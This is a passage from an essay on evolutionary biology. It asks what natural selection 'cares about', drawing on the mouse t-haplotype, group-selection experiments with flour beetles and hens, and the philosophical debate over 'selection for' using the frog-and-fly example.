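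Many versions of *t* have at least one mutation that kills any embryo with two copies of it. A mouse with one copy survives because its + chromosome has a working version of the gene. Geneticists know of at least 16 versions. An embryo that inherits two different ones usually lives, but is sterile if male. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* (Lindholm, Musolf and colleagues, 2013) reports that crosses between carriers of the same lethal version produced litters that were 40 per cent smaller at birth. The mothers had not conceived extra embryos to make up for the loss.

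### How many embryos die

In *Male Segregation Ratio Advantage as a Factor in Maintaining Lethal Alleles* (1957), David Bruck calculated how common a lethal version should become. Suppose that mice mate at random in a very large population, that each female mates with one male, and that carriers are otherwise as healthy as other mice. Let $x$ be the share of carriers among adults of each sex. Of a carrier male's sperm that reach eggs, let $m$ be the share that have *t*. Then *t* is in a share $mx$ of all sperm that reach eggs and a share $x/2$ of eggs.

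An embryo gets *t* from both parents with probability $mx \times x/2 = mx^2/2$, and dies. It gets *t* from exactly one parent with probability $mx(1 - x/2) + (1 - mx)x/2$, which simplifies to $(m + \tfrac{1}{2})x - mx^2$. The share of carriers among the survivors is therefore

$$x' = \frac{(m + \tfrac{1}{2})x - mx^2}{1 - mx^2/2}$$

While *t* is rare, the terms in $x^2$ hardly matter, and the share of carriers grows by a factor of $m + \tfrac{1}{2}$ each generation. If $m$ is 0.95, that is a rise of 45 per cent. As carriers become common they mate with each other more often, more embryos die, and the growth slows. It stops when $x' = x$. Dividing both sides by $x$ and rearranging gives

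$$(1 - x)^2 = \frac{1 - m}{m}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1 - m}{m}}$$

With $m = 0.95$, about 77 per cent of adults are carriers, and about 28 per cent of embryos (0.95 × 0.77² / 2) die each generation. With fair transmission, $m = 0.5$, the formula gives no carriers and no deaths. If every successful sperm from a carrier male had *t*, all adults would be carriers and half the embryos would die.

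### Wild mice carry it less often

Few wild populations come close to these figures. *Fitness Effects of a Selfish Gene* (Carroll, Meagher and colleagues, 2004) cites two surveys, which found that 6.2 per cent of 3,263 mice from the United States, Australia and Europe were carriers, as were 12 per cent of 1,068 Danish mice. For more than half a century, biologists have looked for an explanation.

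Some think the model goes wrong by assuming a large, well-mixed population. Hartl (1970) noted in *Analysis of a general population genetic model of meiotic drive* that mice tend to breed in small family groups, which makes such calculations a very rough guide. A small group can lose *t* by chance, and Lewontin proposed in 1962 that selection between groups also keeps its frequency low. But a little migration between groups is enough to replace the lost copies.

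Carriers may also be weaker than assumed in the model. Carroll and colleagues kept 234 wild-derived mice in ten large enclosures for ten months. Among nearly 2,000 offspring, *t* was 48.5 per cent less common than its transmission rate predicted. Carrier males were less able to hold territories, and females mostly mate with males that hold them. However, these mice had a version of *t* that makes males with two copies sterile and does not kill embryos. Other studies of carriers' health have had conflicting results.

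The best evidence for another explanation comes from a barn near Zurich, where researchers released 12 mice in 2002 and have tracked their descendants since. Manser, Lindholm and colleagues (2011) report in *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element in a Wild House Mouse Population* that *t* fell from 24 per cent of the alleles among the first 50 adults to about 4.5 per cent by the summer of 2008. It declined even though carrier females in the barn lived longer than other females. The researchers suspected that this was because females often mate with several males. In a carrier male, *t* disables about half the sperm, so he does badly when his sperm compete with another male's.

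Manser, König and Lindholm (2020), in *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population*, tested this on later generations in the same barn. Of 682 litters, 47 per cent had more than one father, and the researchers estimated that 61 per cent of females had mated with more than one male. A carrier did as well as other males when he was a litter's only father, but competition reduced his success more than theirs. In laboratory trials against a male without *t*, a carrier sired only 11 per cent of the young. The researchers used that figure in a model and predicted that *t* would die out if more than 58 per cent of females mated with several males. The uncertainty range for that threshold is 52 to 74 per cent, so the prediction of extinction is weak, but the model accounts far better than Bruck's for the fact that only 11.8 per cent of the barn's newborns were carriers. Carriers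 are also more likely to leave the barn, which may explain some of the decline and may help *t* to survive elsewhere.

If 11.8 per cent of mice carry *t*, mating is random and the transmission rate is 90 per cent, *t* would kill fewer than 1 per cent of embryos, compared with 28 per cent in the model. Real populations therefore lose far fewer embryos than the model suggests. But *t* has persisted for more than a million years, killing embryos throughout, with no known benefit to most of its carriers.

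### Whose reproduction?

If "selection cares about reproduction" means the reproduction of mice, *t* is a counterexample. The model population starts with no embryos dying of *t* and ends with more than a quarter dying. Inclusive fitness could explain the animal that gave up an offspring so that its brother could have three, but it can't explain *t*, because a carrier male's relatives gain nothing when he disables half his sperm, and his mate may lose nearly half her litter.

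Whether *t* spreads by natural selection depends on whether mice or chromosomes count as the parents in Price's equation. If mice do, *t* does not spread by selection, because a carrier male has no more pups than his neighbour and *t* gains only because he passes it to more than half of them. That gain appears in the right-hand fraction, for transmission, while the dead embryos appear in the covariance on the left. Selection among mice then only ever works against *t*, as it would if it favoured reproduction. With chromosomes as the parents, the same gain is a difference in how many copies they leave, and counts as selection. Both descriptions fit the arithmetic equally well, so *t* alone cannot settle whether selection can reduce reproduction. A better test needs fair transmission and organisms that out-reproduce their neighbours.

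### What Fisher's theorem says

Many people think such a test must come out in favour of reproduction because of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930 and compared to the second law of thermodynamics. According to the theorem, selection increases fitness at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. In a version for separate generations, the variance is divided by the average fitness. Suppose that in a population that breeds by cloning, half the members leave 4 offspring each and the other half leave 6. The average is 5 and the variance is 1, so the theorem predicts a rise of 1/5. In the next generation, 40 per cent are of the first type and 60 per cent of the second, so the average is 5.2, as predicted.

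Fisher's theorem covers only the part of the change in average fitness that comes directly from some alleles becoming more common, with their effects held fixed. That part cannot be negative, because a variance cannot be negative. Fisher attributed the rest of the change to a changing environment, in which he included the other members of the population, so the theorem does not rule out selection lowering average fitness overall. George Price, who made this reading clear in 1972, concluded that the theorem was correct but less important than Fisher had thought.

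Sotala's essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* takes an example from a textbook by Douglas Futuyma and Mark Kirkpatrick. Some plants in a population of bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which weaken and die, so trees replace bushes. But a trunk takes a lot of resources to grow, and once every plant has one, they all shade each other and bear less fruit than the bushes did.

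An invented example shows how this fits with Fisher's theorem. Suppose a bush surrounded by bushes bears 100 fruits and the first tree bears 120. Shade from the trees reduces every plant's crop by $50s$ fruits, where $s$ is the share of plants that are trees, so a tree bears $120 - 50s$ and a bush $100 - 50s$. A tree always bears 20 more than a bush, so trees take over if the plants breed true and every fruit has an equal chance of becoming a plant. As they spread, the average falls steadily from 100 fruits per plant to 70.

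When half the plants are trees, a tree bears 95 fruits and a bush 75. The average is 85 and the variance is 100, so Fisher's theorem gives a rise of 100/85, or about 1.2 fruits. Trees increase to 55.9 per cent of the plants, which adds 1.2 fruits to the average. But the additional shade lowers the average by 2.9, so it falls to 83.2, even though the theorem is true at every step of the decline.

The essay's other textbook example is a bacterium that makes a toxin and an antidote that protects it. Suppose unprotected cells grow at a rate of 10, cells with only the antidote at 9, and cells that make both at 8. The toxin makers kill their unprotected neighbours and take over, and average growth falls from 10 to 8. Every cell is now immune, so the toxin is useless, and cells that make only the antidote replace those that make both. Without the toxin, the antidote is useless too, and cells that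 make neither spread. Growth is back at 10, and toxin makers can invade again.

Lenski looked for this circle in his flasks but did not find it. Even where there are toxins, it does not always occur. In 2002 Benjamin Kerr and colleagues grew three such strains of *E. coli* together. On plates where cells competed only with their neighbours, all three strains persisted and kept displacing one another, but in well-mixed flasks the strain with only the antidote was soon the only one left. Where the circle occurs, each winning strain reproduces faster than the one it replaces, yet after three replacements the bacteria grow no faster than at the start.

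### Evolution to extinction

Selection can go further and eliminate the population. In 1967 W. D. Hamilton considered a "driving" Y chromosome, which disables sperm carrying an X, so that a male with it has only sons. Suppose each female leaves six surviving young, half of them daughters if the father is an ordinary male. A male with the driving Y has six sons and an ordinary male has three, so the ratio of driving to ordinary males doubles every generation. If the driving Y starts in 1 per cent of males, it is in 72 per cent after eight generations. Females then have less than one daughter each on average. If there are a thousand females at that point, there is about one five generations later.

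Laboratory populations have died out in this way. In 1977 Terrence Lyttle reported eliminating whole cages of fruit flies by attaching a driving element to their Y chromosome. *Polyandry Prevents Extinction* (2010), by Tom Price, Gregory Hurst and Nina Wedell, reports on another fruit fly, in which a driving X chromosome disables sperm carrying a Y and makes males scarce. Populations were more likely to die out when females could mate only once, which fits what happened to *t* in the barn.

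Extinction can also happen without unfair transmission. When the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* starves, its cells gather into mounds, where some become hardy spores. Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer (2003) studied mutants that form few spores by themselves but more than their share when mixed with normal cells. The mutants increased over repeated rounds of starvation, and some of the cultures then died out. Clear cases from the wild are harder to find, partly because a population that has died out leaves little to study.

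Some biologists hope to cause such an extinction on purpose. House mice threaten native species on many islands, and *Controlling invasive rodents via synthetic gene drive and the role of polyandry* (Manser, Cornell and colleagues, 2019) examines a proposal to release mice with an engineered *t* called *t-Sry*, which is meant to eradicate a population by leaving it without females. The paper's model suggests that *t-Sry* would spread much more slowly if females mated with several males, so people would have to release more mice. The people who proposed this want no mice on the island, and they hope to achieve this with an allele that leaves more copies than its rivals.

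### Counting copies instead of mice

One can accept all these cases and still say that selection cares about the reproduction of genes. Where *t* is rare, the average *t* chromosome leaves more copies in the next generation than the average + chromosome, while the embryo deaths leave mice with fewer offspring. Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026), in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, write that selfish genetic elements "legitimize" the gene's-eye view of evolution, which treats genes as the competitors and organisms as their means of competing.

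The gene's-eye view is useful in research. Many genes involved in making sperm and eggs evolve unusually fast, though we might expect genes that do such essential work to change little. Presgraves and colleagues argue that the repeated evolution of driving elements and of alleles that suppress them can explain much of this. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, for example, a gene on the X chromosome disables sperm that carry a Y, and a gene on another chromosome suppresses it. Someone who thought only about what benefits flies would have had little reason to look for either gene.

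But this success makes it harder to say what selection cares about. A gene elsewhere in the mouse loses copies whenever an embryo dies of *t*, so selection also favours alleles that stop *t* from working, although such suppressors seem to be rare in wild mice. Yudkowsky's foxes and rabbits belonged to different populations, but *t* and an allele that suppresses it can occur in the same mouse, and anyone who cared about genes in general would have no reason to favour both.

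Saying that selection cares about whichever alleles are best at getting copied is uninformative, because which alleles are best depends on the circumstances, as it does with *t*. According to *Competition at the Mouse t Complex*, a new version of *t* can spread even if it is inferior both in sperm and in its effects on mice. A rare version seldom meets another copy of itself in an embryo, so it avoids most of the deaths that hold back a common one, but it loses this advantage as it spreads. The successful versions need have nothing in common except that they were leaving more copies at the time, which, as with the moths' colours, is true by definition of anything that selection favours.

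The gene-level statement is still true, and it corrects the expectation that selection will benefit mice. But it describes an allele's share of the next generation, not the number of copies that will ever exist. Selection favours the driving Y because it leaves more descendants than the ordinary Y in every generation, until the females run out and it leaves none. Someone who cared about the number of its copies, and could see this coming, would try to stop it spreading while there were still enough females to keep the population going.

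## Beetles bred for small populations

Many biologists of the 1950s thought that evolution protected the group, so they would not have expected selection to drive a population extinct. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards made the fullest case for this view in a 1962 book. Most animals can breed fast enough to exhaust their food, yet most populations don't, and he concluded that animals limit their own breeding. He suggested that starlings circle over their roost in the evening partly to see how many of them there are, and that they breed less when there are too many. Territories and dominance also reduce breeding, since they keep some adults from mating.

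He also argued that such restraint could evolve because groups whose members bred without limit ran out of food and died out, while groups that held back survived. Biologists call this group selection, meaning genetic change caused by some populations dying out or multiplying more than others. The idea spread well beyond zoology. Tooby (2023) recalls in *On The False Allure of Group Selection* that the anthropologist Marvin Harris once explained warfare and male supremacy as population control produced by selection between cultures.

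### Timid mice in haystacks

George Williams, whose remark about rattlesnakes Yudkowsky borrowed, attacked this reasoning in 1966. Suppose a starling could raise five chicks but stops at three to spare the food, while her neighbour raises five. If the difference is inherited, the next generation will contain more birds like the neighbour, and they will eat the food the first bird saved. In a history of the dispute, Dimond quotes the biologist David Sloan Wilson's summary of the objection, which is that selection should remove animals that help others at their own expense "as surely as if they had bad eyes or faulty teeth".

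Selection between groups might still outweigh selection within them. In 1964 John Maynard Smith worked out what this would take, using imaginary mice that live in haystacks. Mice with at least one copy of an allele A are aggressive, and keep eating and breeding however crowded the haystack gets. Mice with two copies of the alternative, a, are timid and breed less as food runs short. Mated females start the colonies, which grow for several generations. Then all the mice leave and mate at random, and the females start new colonies. If A gets into a haystack, it has taken over by the time the mice leave. But when a haystack has only timid mice, they make the food last, and more mice leave it.

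Suppose each colony begins with one female who has mated with one male, so that it starts with four alleles. If a has frequency $q$ in the whole population, all four are a with probability $q^4$, and that share of the haystacks stays timid. If a timid haystack sends out $K$ mice for every one from an aggressive haystack, the frequency of a in the next round is

$$q' = \frac{Kq^4}{Kq^4 + 1 - q^4}$$

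Timidity spreads only if $q'$ is greater than $q$, which works out as

$$K > 1 + \frac{1}{q} + \frac{1}{q^2} + \frac{1}{q^3}$$

When half the alleles are timid, a timid haystack must send out more than 15 times as many mice as an aggressive one. When a tenth are timid, the figure rises to 1,111 times. Even when almost every mouse is timid, a few aggressive mice could invade unless a timid haystack sent out at least about four times as many mice as an aggressive one.

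Wynne-Edwards replied that the model's assumptions were unrealistic, and that with better ones group selection would preserve the groups that conserved their food. Later models dropped the assumption that A takes over completely before the mice mix, which made the conditions for group selection to work less strict. But by the late 1960s, most biologists had accepted that selection between groups would seldom overcome selection within them. Tooby, who shares that view, calls clearing away such misconceptions the most important advance in evolutionary biology since Darwin.

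Wilson defended group selection but agreed with Williams about the origin of its early versions. People know both selfishness and self-sacrifice from their own societies, so they naturally attributed organised purposes to groups, species and even whole ecosystems. A fishing village running out of fish might agree to catch fewer. Wynne-Edwards proposed a mechanism by which birds could reach a similar result, but it needed far more favourable conditions than the village does.

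### Wade's beetles

Group selection could work well under arranged conditions even if it is rare in nature. Wade (1976), in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, arranged such conditions for red flour beetles. For each treatment he kept 48 separate populations, each started with 16 adults. After 37 days, roughly one generation, he counted the adults. In one treatment he used beetles from the largest populations to start the next 48, again with 16 adults each, and in another he used beetles from the smallest. In a control treatment, each population supplied the founders for one new population, so none could spread at another's expense.

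The populations responded to selection within three or four generations, and at times they differed from the controls by more than 200 per cent. A population cannot be 200 per cent smaller than another, so this figure must describe the populations selected for large size, which at times had more than three times as many adults as the controls.

The controls also shrank, from more than 200 adults to about 50 over nine of the 37-day intervals, although Wade was not choosing between them. He attributed the fall to selection among individual beetles within each population. Cannibalism could well produce such a decline. According to *Cannibalism in invasive, native and biocontrol populations of the harlequin ladybird*, an animal that eats its own kind can get a nutritious meal and reduce the competition it faces. A beetle that eats its neighbours' eggs may therefore leave more young than those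 neighbours do, while the population shrinks. Inbreeding may also have contributed, since the descendants of 16 beetles soon have to mate with relatives.

### How the small populations stayed small

Wade ran separate tests on beetles from the different treatments to find out why their population sizes differed. He concluded that fecundity (the number of eggs a female lays), development time, body weight and cannibalism were all partly responsible. Someone who shared Wynne-Edwards's expectations might have predicted that the beetles in the small populations would lay fewer eggs and not harm one another.

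So lower fecundity may have been part of the answer. But Wynne-Edwards had in mind animals that breed less when they are crowded and more when they have room. A beetle that lays few eggs in all conditions is merely less fertile. To show restraint in his sense, Wade's females would have had to lay fewer eggs when more beetles were around them.

Wilson, reviewing the beetle experiments in 1983, thought they had mainly affected rates of cannibalism. Yudkowsky made this the moral of the story, in a version that many of his readers know. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Deep atheism and AI risk*, quotes him as saying that the adults in the small populations adapted to "cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae". Carlsmith could not find this result in Wade's 1976 paper, which Yudkowsky had cited. According to a chart on the paper's last page, adults from the populations selected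 for small size ate fewer eggs and larvae than adults from the controls did, and about as many as adults from the populations selected for large size. Carlsmith saw nothing about female larvae, and wondered whether the result came from another paper.

If Carlsmith read the chart correctly, cannibalism by adults cannot explain why some populations were smaller than others, because adults in the smallest populations were no more cannibalistic than those in the largest. *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish* reports that later experiments by Wade (1979), and by David McCauley and Wade (1980), showed that population size in these beetles evolved through *larvae* eating eggs, a habit with a genetic basis.

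This fits other findings about who eats whom. In *Effects of flour conditioning on cannibalism of T. castaneum eggs and pupae*, larvae ate 12 eggs over four days, adult females ate seven, and adult males ate the fewest. Perhaps the females were the cannibals in an earlier version of Yudkowsky's story and a retelling made them the victims, but this is a guess. Cannibalism is also clearly heritable in a related species, the confused flour beetle. In *Physiological Bases of Genetic Differences in Cannibalism Behavior*, Giray, Luyten and colleagues (2001) describe inbred strains with high and low rates of cannibalism that stayed different for more than twenty years without selection to maintain the difference. They add that cannibalism has dramatic effects on population size in that species.

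Yudkowsky was therefore right that cannibalism helped keep the populations small, but the evidence points to larvae eating eggs, and the paper he cited doesn't support his claim about female larvae. His main point still holds, because Wade selected for a low count of adults on day 37, and an egg eaten by a larva lowers that count as much as an egg that was never laid.

Cannibalism should also evolve more easily than restraint. A female who lays fewer eggs is at a disadvantage within her population, so selection among the beetles works against Wade's selection among the populations. A larva that eats an egg gets a meal and removes a future rival, so the two kinds of selection can work together. Cannibalism carries risks such as disease, and with only 16 founders the egg may well be a relative, but it is still a much smaller sacrifice than laying fewer eggs.

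### What the beetles say about group selection

A forum reply to Yudkowsky, *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?*, objects that the beetles prove the group selectionists right. It argues that if smaller populations are less likely to eat all their food, the group survives whether it stays small through cannibalism or abstinence.

The reply is right that choosing between populations changed them, and quickly. Lecture slides from the University of Utah give the usual argument for expecting less. Groups differ from one another less than individuals do and last for many generations, so selection between them should be weak and slow. In flour beetles, the slides note, it was stronger than the models predicted. According to Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, Charles Goodnight, a student of Wade's, reviewed the laboratory experiments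 and concluded that group selection had been effective in every one. Wade and David Craig suggested that this is because some genes have effects that depend on which other genes they occur with, and selection between groups may be able to act on these combinations where selection among individuals cannot.

Wynne-Edwards had also predicted that animals would keep their populations small through displays, territories and restraint, and the beetle results don't support that. The claim that group selection can limit a population is different from the claim that it will make animals considerate, but the two are easy to confuse because, for a person, they go together. If a town council asked its officials to reduce the number of children in the town, they would think of contraception, or of cheaper housing somewhere else. They would know many other things the council wanted, so they would rule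 out most of the possible means, including eating the children, without noticing. Wade's procedure selected only on the number of beetles, so nothing in it ruled out cannibalism.

The mistake is about human preferences, and it doesn't settle whether selection cares about anything. A being that wanted only small populations would have been as satisfied with cannibalism as with restraint, just as a being that cared only about calves would have let the old elephant starve. But the beetles do rule out one way of making predictions. When we apply Dennett's intentional stance to people, we infer most of their wants from our own, and this usually works. Anyone who did the same with the beetles would have predicted the right number of adults but wrongly expected restraint to produce it.

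### Hens selected by the cage

In another well-known experiment, selection between groups of laying hens produced a result that a kind person would have wanted. Hens that share a crowded cage peck one another, sometimes to death, and egg producers often trim their beaks to limit the damage. Breeding from the best layer in each cage may not produce more eggs, because she may have done well by bullying the others, and her daughters will then share a cage with other bullies.

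In *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (1996), the geneticist William Muir describes housing the daughters of each cock together and keeping or rejecting them as a group. Annual mortality fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the third, about the same as among unselected hens that lived alone, where no other hen could peck them. Average survival rose from 169 days of the year to 348, and the number of eggs per hen originally housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of the extra eggs came from hens living about twice as long, but the hens also laid faster, going from roughly 0.54 eggs per day alive to 0.68.

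Selection may not have caused all of such a steep fall in a single generation. Muir kept his unselected hens in single cages, so their mortality doesn't show how many would have died in a shared cage in the same year. If conditions in the hen house also improved between the two generations, that would explain part of the fall. Selection probably still caused much of it, since *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish* cites Muir's work among several studies in which traits responded to group selection after failing to respond to individual selection.

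Muir's cages also provided conditions for group selection that are rare outdoors. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists the conditions under which group selection is most effective: groups are small, consist of close relatives and rarely exchange members, and failed groups leave no survivors to breed elsewhere. A breeder with cages can impose all of these. Since the hens in a cage shared a father, inclusive fitness could also explain why they came to spare one another. Wilson regarded the two explanations as different ways of analysing the same process, while many of his opponents thought the overlap made group selection an unnecessary explanation.

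The hens became gentler because Muir selected for egg production, which fell when hens killed each other. If he had instead kept the cages with the lowest feed bills, a cage whose hens killed half their sisters in the first month would have done very well, because it would have had fewer hens to feed.

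## A frog, a fly and a pellet, and which property was selected for

William Muir could say what he was selecting his hens for because he had decided to count eggs, but nobody chose what to count in the ponds where frogs evolved. A hungry frog snaps at small dark things that move past it. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues, who recorded signals from the nerve between a frog's eye and its brain, wrote that a frog will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move. It will also snap at a small dark pellet that someone rolls past. Suppose the ancestral ponds had no pellets, and everything small, dark and moving there was a fly. Frogs that snapped at such things caught flies, ate well and left more young. Selection favoured snapping, but was it selecting for catching flies, getting food, or hitting small dark moving things?

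People always care about a thing under some description. Suppose hospital staff move the boy with pneumonia to bed 4 without his mother knowing, and she overhears that the boy in bed 4 is getting worse. She feels sorry for him, but she isn't frightened until she learns that he is her son. Her fear depends on how she thinks of him, but his weight doesn't, so if the boy in bed 4 weighs 12 kilos, her son does too.

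Philosophers call a statement intensional, with an *s*, if it can become false when we swap one description of a thing for another description of the same thing. "She is frightened for her son" is intensional, whereas "her son weighs 12 kilos" is extensional, meaning it stays true however we describe him. If natural selection cares about something, there should be a fact that distinguishes what it cares about from whatever happens to come with it.

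### Small balls and green balls

In 1984, Elliott Sober proposed a distinction that philosophers still use for such cases. Sober (2010) explains it again in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, using a toy. Discs divide the inside into levels, and each disc has smaller holes than the one above it. The toy contains large red balls, medium yellow ones and small green ones. When someone shakes it, the red balls stay at the top, the yellow ones settle in the middle and the green ones reach the bottom.

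If reaching the bottom counts as success, there has been selection *of* small balls and selection *of* green balls, because the small balls are the green ones. But there has been selection *for* small size only, because size let them through the holes. If someone painted every ball blue, the small ones would still get through. For living things, Sober says there is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms in that population to reproduce more. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Selection *of* animals with hearts was also selection *of* animals whose hearts thump, but there was selection *for* pumping only.

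### The argument of *What Darwin Got Wrong*

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini published *What Darwin Got Wrong* in 2010. Both were atheists, and neither doubted that living things have common ancestors. They doubted that natural selection explains how organisms came to have their traits, and the second half of the book argues that the theory cannot make sense of "selection for". Sober reconstructs the main argument in four premises. Applied to the frog, it runs:

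1. If there was selection for catching flies but not for hitting dark specks, certain counterfactuals must be true, meaning statements about what would have happened in other circumstances. For instance, if the specks had been pellets, the snapping frogs would not have done better than other frogs.
2. Such statements can be true only if natural selection is an agent with one of the traits in mind, or if there are laws about which traits selection is for.
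3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws.

It follows that when two traits always occur together, there is never selection for one and not for the other.

Fodor's earlier paper *Against Darwinism* illustrates the second premise with a grandmother who breeds zinnias for market. The zinnias that fetch the best prices also happen to have the most elaborate roots, but she is selecting for price and may know nothing about roots. If buyers began to prefer zinnias with short roots, she would breed those, and we know this because we know what she wants. Natural selection doesn't want anything, and Fodor thinks that people who write about Mother Nature or selfish genes are replacing the grandmother with a fictional breeder. He objects that "Nothing cramps one's causal powers like not existing," and points out that nobody believes in a Granny Gravity who likes objects to fall at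 a particular rate.

The fourth premise rests on how much a trait's value depends on the creature's other traits and its surroundings. Thick fur helps a bear in the Arctic but would not help a frog there or a bear in the Congo. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini argue that a law about fitness would need a separate term for every kind of creature and every kind of surroundings, and more than ten thousand species, they note, are said to share Central Park alone. In their view, biologists can trace the particular causes that made giraffes' necks long or spiders spin webs, but these histories do not amount to a theory. In a letter to the Times Literary Supplement, reproduced in the blog post *In the TLS, F & P-P claim an “egregious misreading”* (2010), they compared Darwin to a stockbroker whose advice is to buy low and sell high. The advice is correct but useless to anyone who doesn't already know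 which shares will rise.

### Finding a cause and being one

Many reviewers took *What Darwin Got Wrong* to deny that anyone can tell causes from correlations. *What Darwin Got Wrong Update for the paperback edition* rejects that reading. It accepts that there is a fact about which of two linked traits causes reproduction, and that scientists can discover it by suppressing one trait and keeping the other. Someone who gets tipsy on whisky with ice can find out which is responsible by trying each alone. But the update argues that natural selection "can't look inside, and it can't run experiments". On this account, selection responds only to correlations between traits and fitness, and two traits that always go together are equally correlated with fitness.

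This objection treats natural selection as an investigator who has the data but cannot interpret them. The toy selects small balls simply by letting them fall through its holes, without having to discover that size matters and colour doesn't. Sober similarly replies that selection for a trait is a causal fact, and that people can use experiments to discover the causal facts about a mindless process. An animal would live if we could silence its heart without stopping it from pumping, but would die if we stopped the pumping and kept the noise. Geneticists do something similar when they disable one of two linked genes, then the other, then both.

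In a review that Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini quote, Peter Godfrey-Smith wrote that if one of two linked traits causes greater reproductive success, then that trait is the one being selected for. Sober makes this a definition. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's second defence was that the theory then explains a trait's causing success only by the fact that it causes success, which is like explaining that John is unmarried by saying that he is a bachelor. This would be a good objection if biologists were trying to explain why there was selection for a trait by saying that it caused success. But they usually want to explain a different fact, which is that the trait is now common. Dark wings hid moths from birds in 1860, and that helps to explain why most moths around Manchester were dark in 1898.

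Sober accepts the first and third premises and disputes the other two. Against the fourth, he offers Ronald Fisher's model of the sex ratio. Suppose a population of 80 males and 20 females produces 100 young. Each of the young has one father and one mother, so females average 5 young and males 1.25. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, a parent who has only daughters can expect four times as many grandchildren per child as a parent who has only sons. In such populations, a surplus of males therefore produces selection for having daughters. By the same generalisation, a surplus of females would have produced selection for having sons. Sober thinks such models, when stated carefully, are true by mathematics alone. He doesn't mind if people refuse to call them laws for that reason, since they only have to support counterfactuals for the argument to work.

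Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini answered that mathematical models do not describe causes. That may be fair for Price's equation, which applies equally whether the cause is a leaking roof or a hungry bird. It is less fair to Fisher's model, which specifies the cause, a shortage of females, and how it works. They are probably right that no single law predicts which traits will succeed everywhere, but Sober never claims there is one. He says they have missed "the middle ground", where biologists have theories of sex ratios, foraging and cooperation, each with its own generalisations.

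The second premise also requires more than ordinary causal claims seem to need. If a woman slips on a banana skin and falls, most people would say that she would not have fallen had she not slipped, without knowing any law about banana skins or supposing that anyone intended her fall. Philosophers disagree about whether some law must lie behind every such claim, and Sober takes no side. But if a law is necessary, it need not mention bananas, and a law behind the frogs' success need not mention selection. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini even accept that polar bears are white partly because white bears were better hidden from prey, which is enough to say that there was selection for being hidden.

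Biologists can also detect selection without knowing what it is for. Richard Lewontin, reviewing the book for The New York Review of Books, recalls that Theodosius Dobzhansky spent most of his life showing that selection changed the proportions of certain chromosome variants in wild fruit flies from season to season. Dobzhansky belonged to a minority of biologists who are content to show that a variant has an advantage without asking why. The blog post *more on the fodor and piatelli palmerini thing* goes further and holds that there is no selection "for" anything, only selection. On this view, the principle of natural selection is a formal model, and people must look elsewhere to interpret it in each case. That describes the equations well, but the sizes of the holes are as much a part of the toy as the balls are, whether or not an equation includes them.

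Ned Block and Philip Kitcher's answer, also from 2010, bears more directly on caring. In their Boston Review article, as quoted in the blog post *useful gathering* (2010), they say that, in the only way that matters to evolutionary biology, "selection-for is extensional rather than intensional". Causes have their effects however we describe them. A frog absorbs water through its skin, and since water is H<sub>2</sub>O, no experiment could give the frog one without the other. If there was selection for absorbing water, there was selection for absorbing H<sub>2</sub>O. But a person who has never heard of hydrogen can want water without wanting H<sub>2</sub>O, just as the mother could fear for her son without fearing for the boy in bed 4. Selection for a property does have an object of a kind, since it separates size from colour, but that object is a property in the world and not anyone's way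 of thinking about it.

### Flies, food or dark specks

We can apply the same method of suppressing one trait at a time to the frog in a thought experiment. Suppose frogs of one type snap at anything small, dark and moving, while frogs of another type never snap and feed on something else. Each row below describes a pond where only one kind of thing moves.

| What moves in the pond | Small and dark? | Fly? | Nourishing? | Do the snappers leave more young? |
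|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drifting pellets | Yes | No | No | No |
| Small black beetles | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Flies with no food value | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Large white moths | No | No | Yes | No |

The snappers do better only where the moving things are small, dark and nourishing, because they get nothing from the pellets and never snap at the moths. Whether the things are flies makes no further difference. The ancestral frogs did live on flies, but catching flies mattered only because it got them food.

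Counterfactuals can't settle which of the two remaining properties was selected for, because both were necessary. Unlike the heart's noise, which is a side effect that contributes nothing to survival, the dark speck and the food belong to a single chain of causes. A moving speck sets off the tongue, the tongue brings back an insect, and the frog digests it and makes eggs. By Sober's definition, there was selection for responding to specks, for getting food and for making eggs. If a biologist asks what the frog's eye was selected to do, "respond to specks" is a sensible answer, and if she asks about the whole act of snapping, "get food" is better. But no causal fact makes one link the real object of selection and the others only means to it.

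It is also unclear which imaginary ponds to consider. Fodor says the relevant ones are "nearby", meaning close to how things actually were, and admits that the answer depends mostly on this word, which usually goes unexplained. A pond full of black beetles seems close to the original, but a pond of flies with no food value may not be. Ruling out that second pond would remove the row that best separates flies from food.

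Daniel Dennett had accepted much of this in the 1980s and did not think it threatened Darwin. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), he describes a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. Someone ships it to Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas, which are the same size and weight. Its insides haven't changed, but once its new owner has chosen it because it accepts quarter-balboas, its job is to detect them. Just after the move, there may be no fact about which coin it is detecting. Dennett thinks the same is true of organisms. The panda strips bamboo with an enlarged wrist bone, and in his view there is no deeper fact about whether the bone was meant as a wrist bone or as a thumb. Biologists can find reasons for a design by working out what it was good for, even though no one ever had those reasons in mind.

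A defender of Darwin can easily accept this position, but it is harder to accept for someone who thinks that selection literally cares, because a person who cares can usually tell us what they care about. An angler may want fish to eat, to sell or to boast about, and we can find out which by asking him or by offering him one of these without the others. With the frogs' ancestors we can only do the second kind of test, and its results are consistent with several answers.

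### How a frog can make a mistake

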